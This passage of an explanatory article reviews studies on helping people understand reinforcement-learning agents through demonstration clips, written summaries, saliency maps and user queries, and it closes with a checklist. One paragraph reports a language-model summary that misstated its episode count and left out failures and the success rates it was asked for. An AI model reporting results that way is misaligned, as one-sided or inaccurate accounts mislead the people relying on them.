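| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

The difference in the medical task was significant (p < 0.001), and it fits what people said they had done. Seventy-eight percent described looking for similar cases, and only one person described inferring a goal. On the grid, 15 percent described imitation, 27 percent described inferring rewards, and the other answers were too vague to classify. The 20 people who described inferring rewards got 66 percent right, compared with 27 percent for the 11 who described imitation. People who had understood the agent were probably more able to explain its goal, so this gap doesn't show that inferring rewards is the better method.

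Each type of summary had only one version per task, so the particular examples may explain some of the difference. Still, the medical result is a good reason to ask a few test viewers how they make their predictions before settling on the examples. Even the better group in the medical task got more than half of its predictions wrong.

Another approach is to pick examples that contradict what viewers would otherwise expect. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a study of this kind, in which people watched robot demonstrations and then predicted the robot's behaviour in new environments. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein present a related program in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). The program keeps an estimate of what the viewer believes about the agent's rewards and picks demonstrations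 that should bring this belief closer to the truth. They tested it on simulated viewers, not people.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried showing people what a robot would not do. Thirty-nine people learned how two robots moved around a grid, for example when one would take a detour to avoid mud. After watching correct demonstrations, one group predicted the robot's route in new layouts, and a second group did the same and explained its reasoning. A third group saw a wrong route, usually a mistake that many people in an earlier study had made, and had to explain and correct it.

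None of Narayan's six hypotheses held up. In a test a day or so later, the two groups that had given explanations had improved slightly and the first group had got slightly worse, but the differences weren't significant (p = 0.59 for correct routes). Only 30 people returned for that test, including eight of the 13 who had explained their own predictions. Narayan interprets the trend as a sign of better retention, but these numbers don't support that conclusion. The study also has limited bearing on clips of failures, because the wrong routes were people's mistaken predictions, not the robot's actions.

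### Words and heat maps instead of more clips

People can read a written summary of many episodes in the time it takes to watch a few clips. Admoni and colleagues built a system in which a program turns 50 recorded episodes into text, and a language model then describes the agent's habits. They tested it on agents that had to find a key and open a door within 70 steps. One could see far ahead, one could see only nearby squares, and one acted at random.

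Participants first watched two minutes of full episodes, then rated a written summary and a video made with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They rated the text higher on every measure, including clarity and completeness. In the matching test, each participant saw only one kind of summary and picked the matching agent from three short videos. They did better than guessing, but not significantly better with text than with video. The test measured only whether they could recognise an agent, so it doesn't show which format is better for judging how often an agent succeeds or where it fails.

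Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the written summaries against videos of about two minutes. Out of 1, the summaries scored 0.81 for covering the points the students had made and 0.82 for making points the students agreed with, with a partial match counted as half. Those scores are fairly good, but students can't check a statement about how often something happens from two minutes of video.

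The published sample summary has this weakness. It refers to 70 episodes, although the language model received 50. It also describes no failed episode and leaves out the success rates that the instructions asked for. The agent failed in 7 percent of 500 test episodes, and at that rate there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the 50 episodes was a failure. A written summary can therefore be as one-sided as a video, and readers may find the omissions harder to notice. It is safest to calculate the rates directly from the record and let the language model write only the description.

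*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern. Twenty people answered six questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. On average, they got 4.25 right with a summary designed to show coordination and 3.1 with separate diagrams of each agent. Yet they rated the better summary only slightly higher for completeness and not significantly higher on anything else, so viewers' satisfaction is a poor substitute for testing what they understood.

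Saliency maps, the heat maps that Huber and colleagues tested, instead add information to each clip. The researchers divided 133 people into four groups, which saw random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of three Pac-Man agents, with or without the maps. Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, as most important to it. They also chose the better agent from each pair.

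The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at identifying the important objects and were more satisfied. The maps made no significant difference on any measure, although people who had both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and maps tended to write the best descriptions. When people compared agents, the maps seemed to help those who saw random clips but hardly changed the result for those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers, and one wondered whether it was better for an agent to look around the board or to focus on a small area. Each map covers only a single decision, so it can't make up for decisions that the summary leaves out.

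### Letting viewers ask for clips

All these summaries depend on someone else's idea of what the viewer needs. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers request clips themselves. A viewer uses menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the system searches a library of recordings for matches. For example, a viewer of Frogger can ask for clips that start on the road with a car to the left and end with the frog drowning. The Frogger menus allow almost 11 billion different requests.

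In a first study, 40 people without special training matched requests to clips and to written descriptions. About 90 percent answered correctly on four of the six questions, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. A second study asked people with some knowledge of AI to find an agent's faults. They did better with the query system than with HIGHLIGHTS, and Amitai and colleagues observed them form and then test ideas about the agent.

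This is promising for finding weak spots, because a viewer who suspects a problem can look for it directly. But it also makes it easy for viewers to produce one-sided summaries. Someone who asks for drownings will see only drownings, and after watching ten may conclude that the frog drowns all the time. The system could also show how many attempts started the same way and what share of them ended in the river, which would take little extra work once the recordings are in a library.

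Viewers also have to think of the right question, and someone who never wonders about the river won't ask about it. Several participants wanted to see how the driving agent reacted to emergency vehicles or obstacles on the road, but the menus didn't let them ask for this. It is therefore better to start with a fixed summary that labels failures, then let viewers follow up with queries.

### Whether a success rate makes clips unnecessary

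If the success rate is the best evidence of how good an agent is, clips are pointless for some decisions and could only distract from the answer. For example, someone choosing between two agents for the same task should take the one with the higher rate if the agents will work under the test conditions, their failures are equally serious, and the tests were large enough to show a real difference between them.

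A single success rate isn't enough for most decisions, because it doesn't show how failures depend on the situation. The frog agent in the ten-clip example fails in 1 percent of the test crossings, but it would fail in about 4 percent of a user's crossings if half of them were in fast traffic. Two agents that both succeed 99 percent of the time could also need very different supervision, if one fails unpredictably and the other fails only when a log is close to the left edge.

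Separate rates for each situation would solve much of this problem without any clips, and every summary should include them if there are enough runs. However, they cover only the situations that somebody thought to count. The person who divided the crossings into slow and fast traffic might never have considered the position of the logs. A viewer who watches three failures may notice that the frog was near the left edge each time, which a table of rates by traffic speed wouldn't show. Three clips are too few to establish the pattern, but the viewer can then ask for a count.

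A rate also leaves out what a failure looks like. Someone who has to step in needs to know whether they will get any warning and how long they have to react. An engineer needs to see what the agent did before the failure. For both, the clips are the main evidence, and the rate indicates how much attention each kind of failure deserves.

### How to check someone else's summary

Most people see summaries that they had no part in making. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

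1. **What is the success rate, and how many attempts is it based on?** If the maker doesn't give it, the share of successful clips is not a substitute.
2. **Who picked the clips, and by what rule?** "Highlights" is not a rule. "The first ten attempts on Monday" is one, and so is "the best of 500".
3. **Do the tests resemble the intended use?** A fair sample from easy conditions is still a poor guide to hard ones.
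4. **Does the summary include failures, and how common is each kind?** If ten random clips show no failure, the agent may still fail once in every five or ten attempts.
5. **If it compares agents, did both face the same situations under the same selection rule?** If not, the better-looking agent may just have had the more generous editor.
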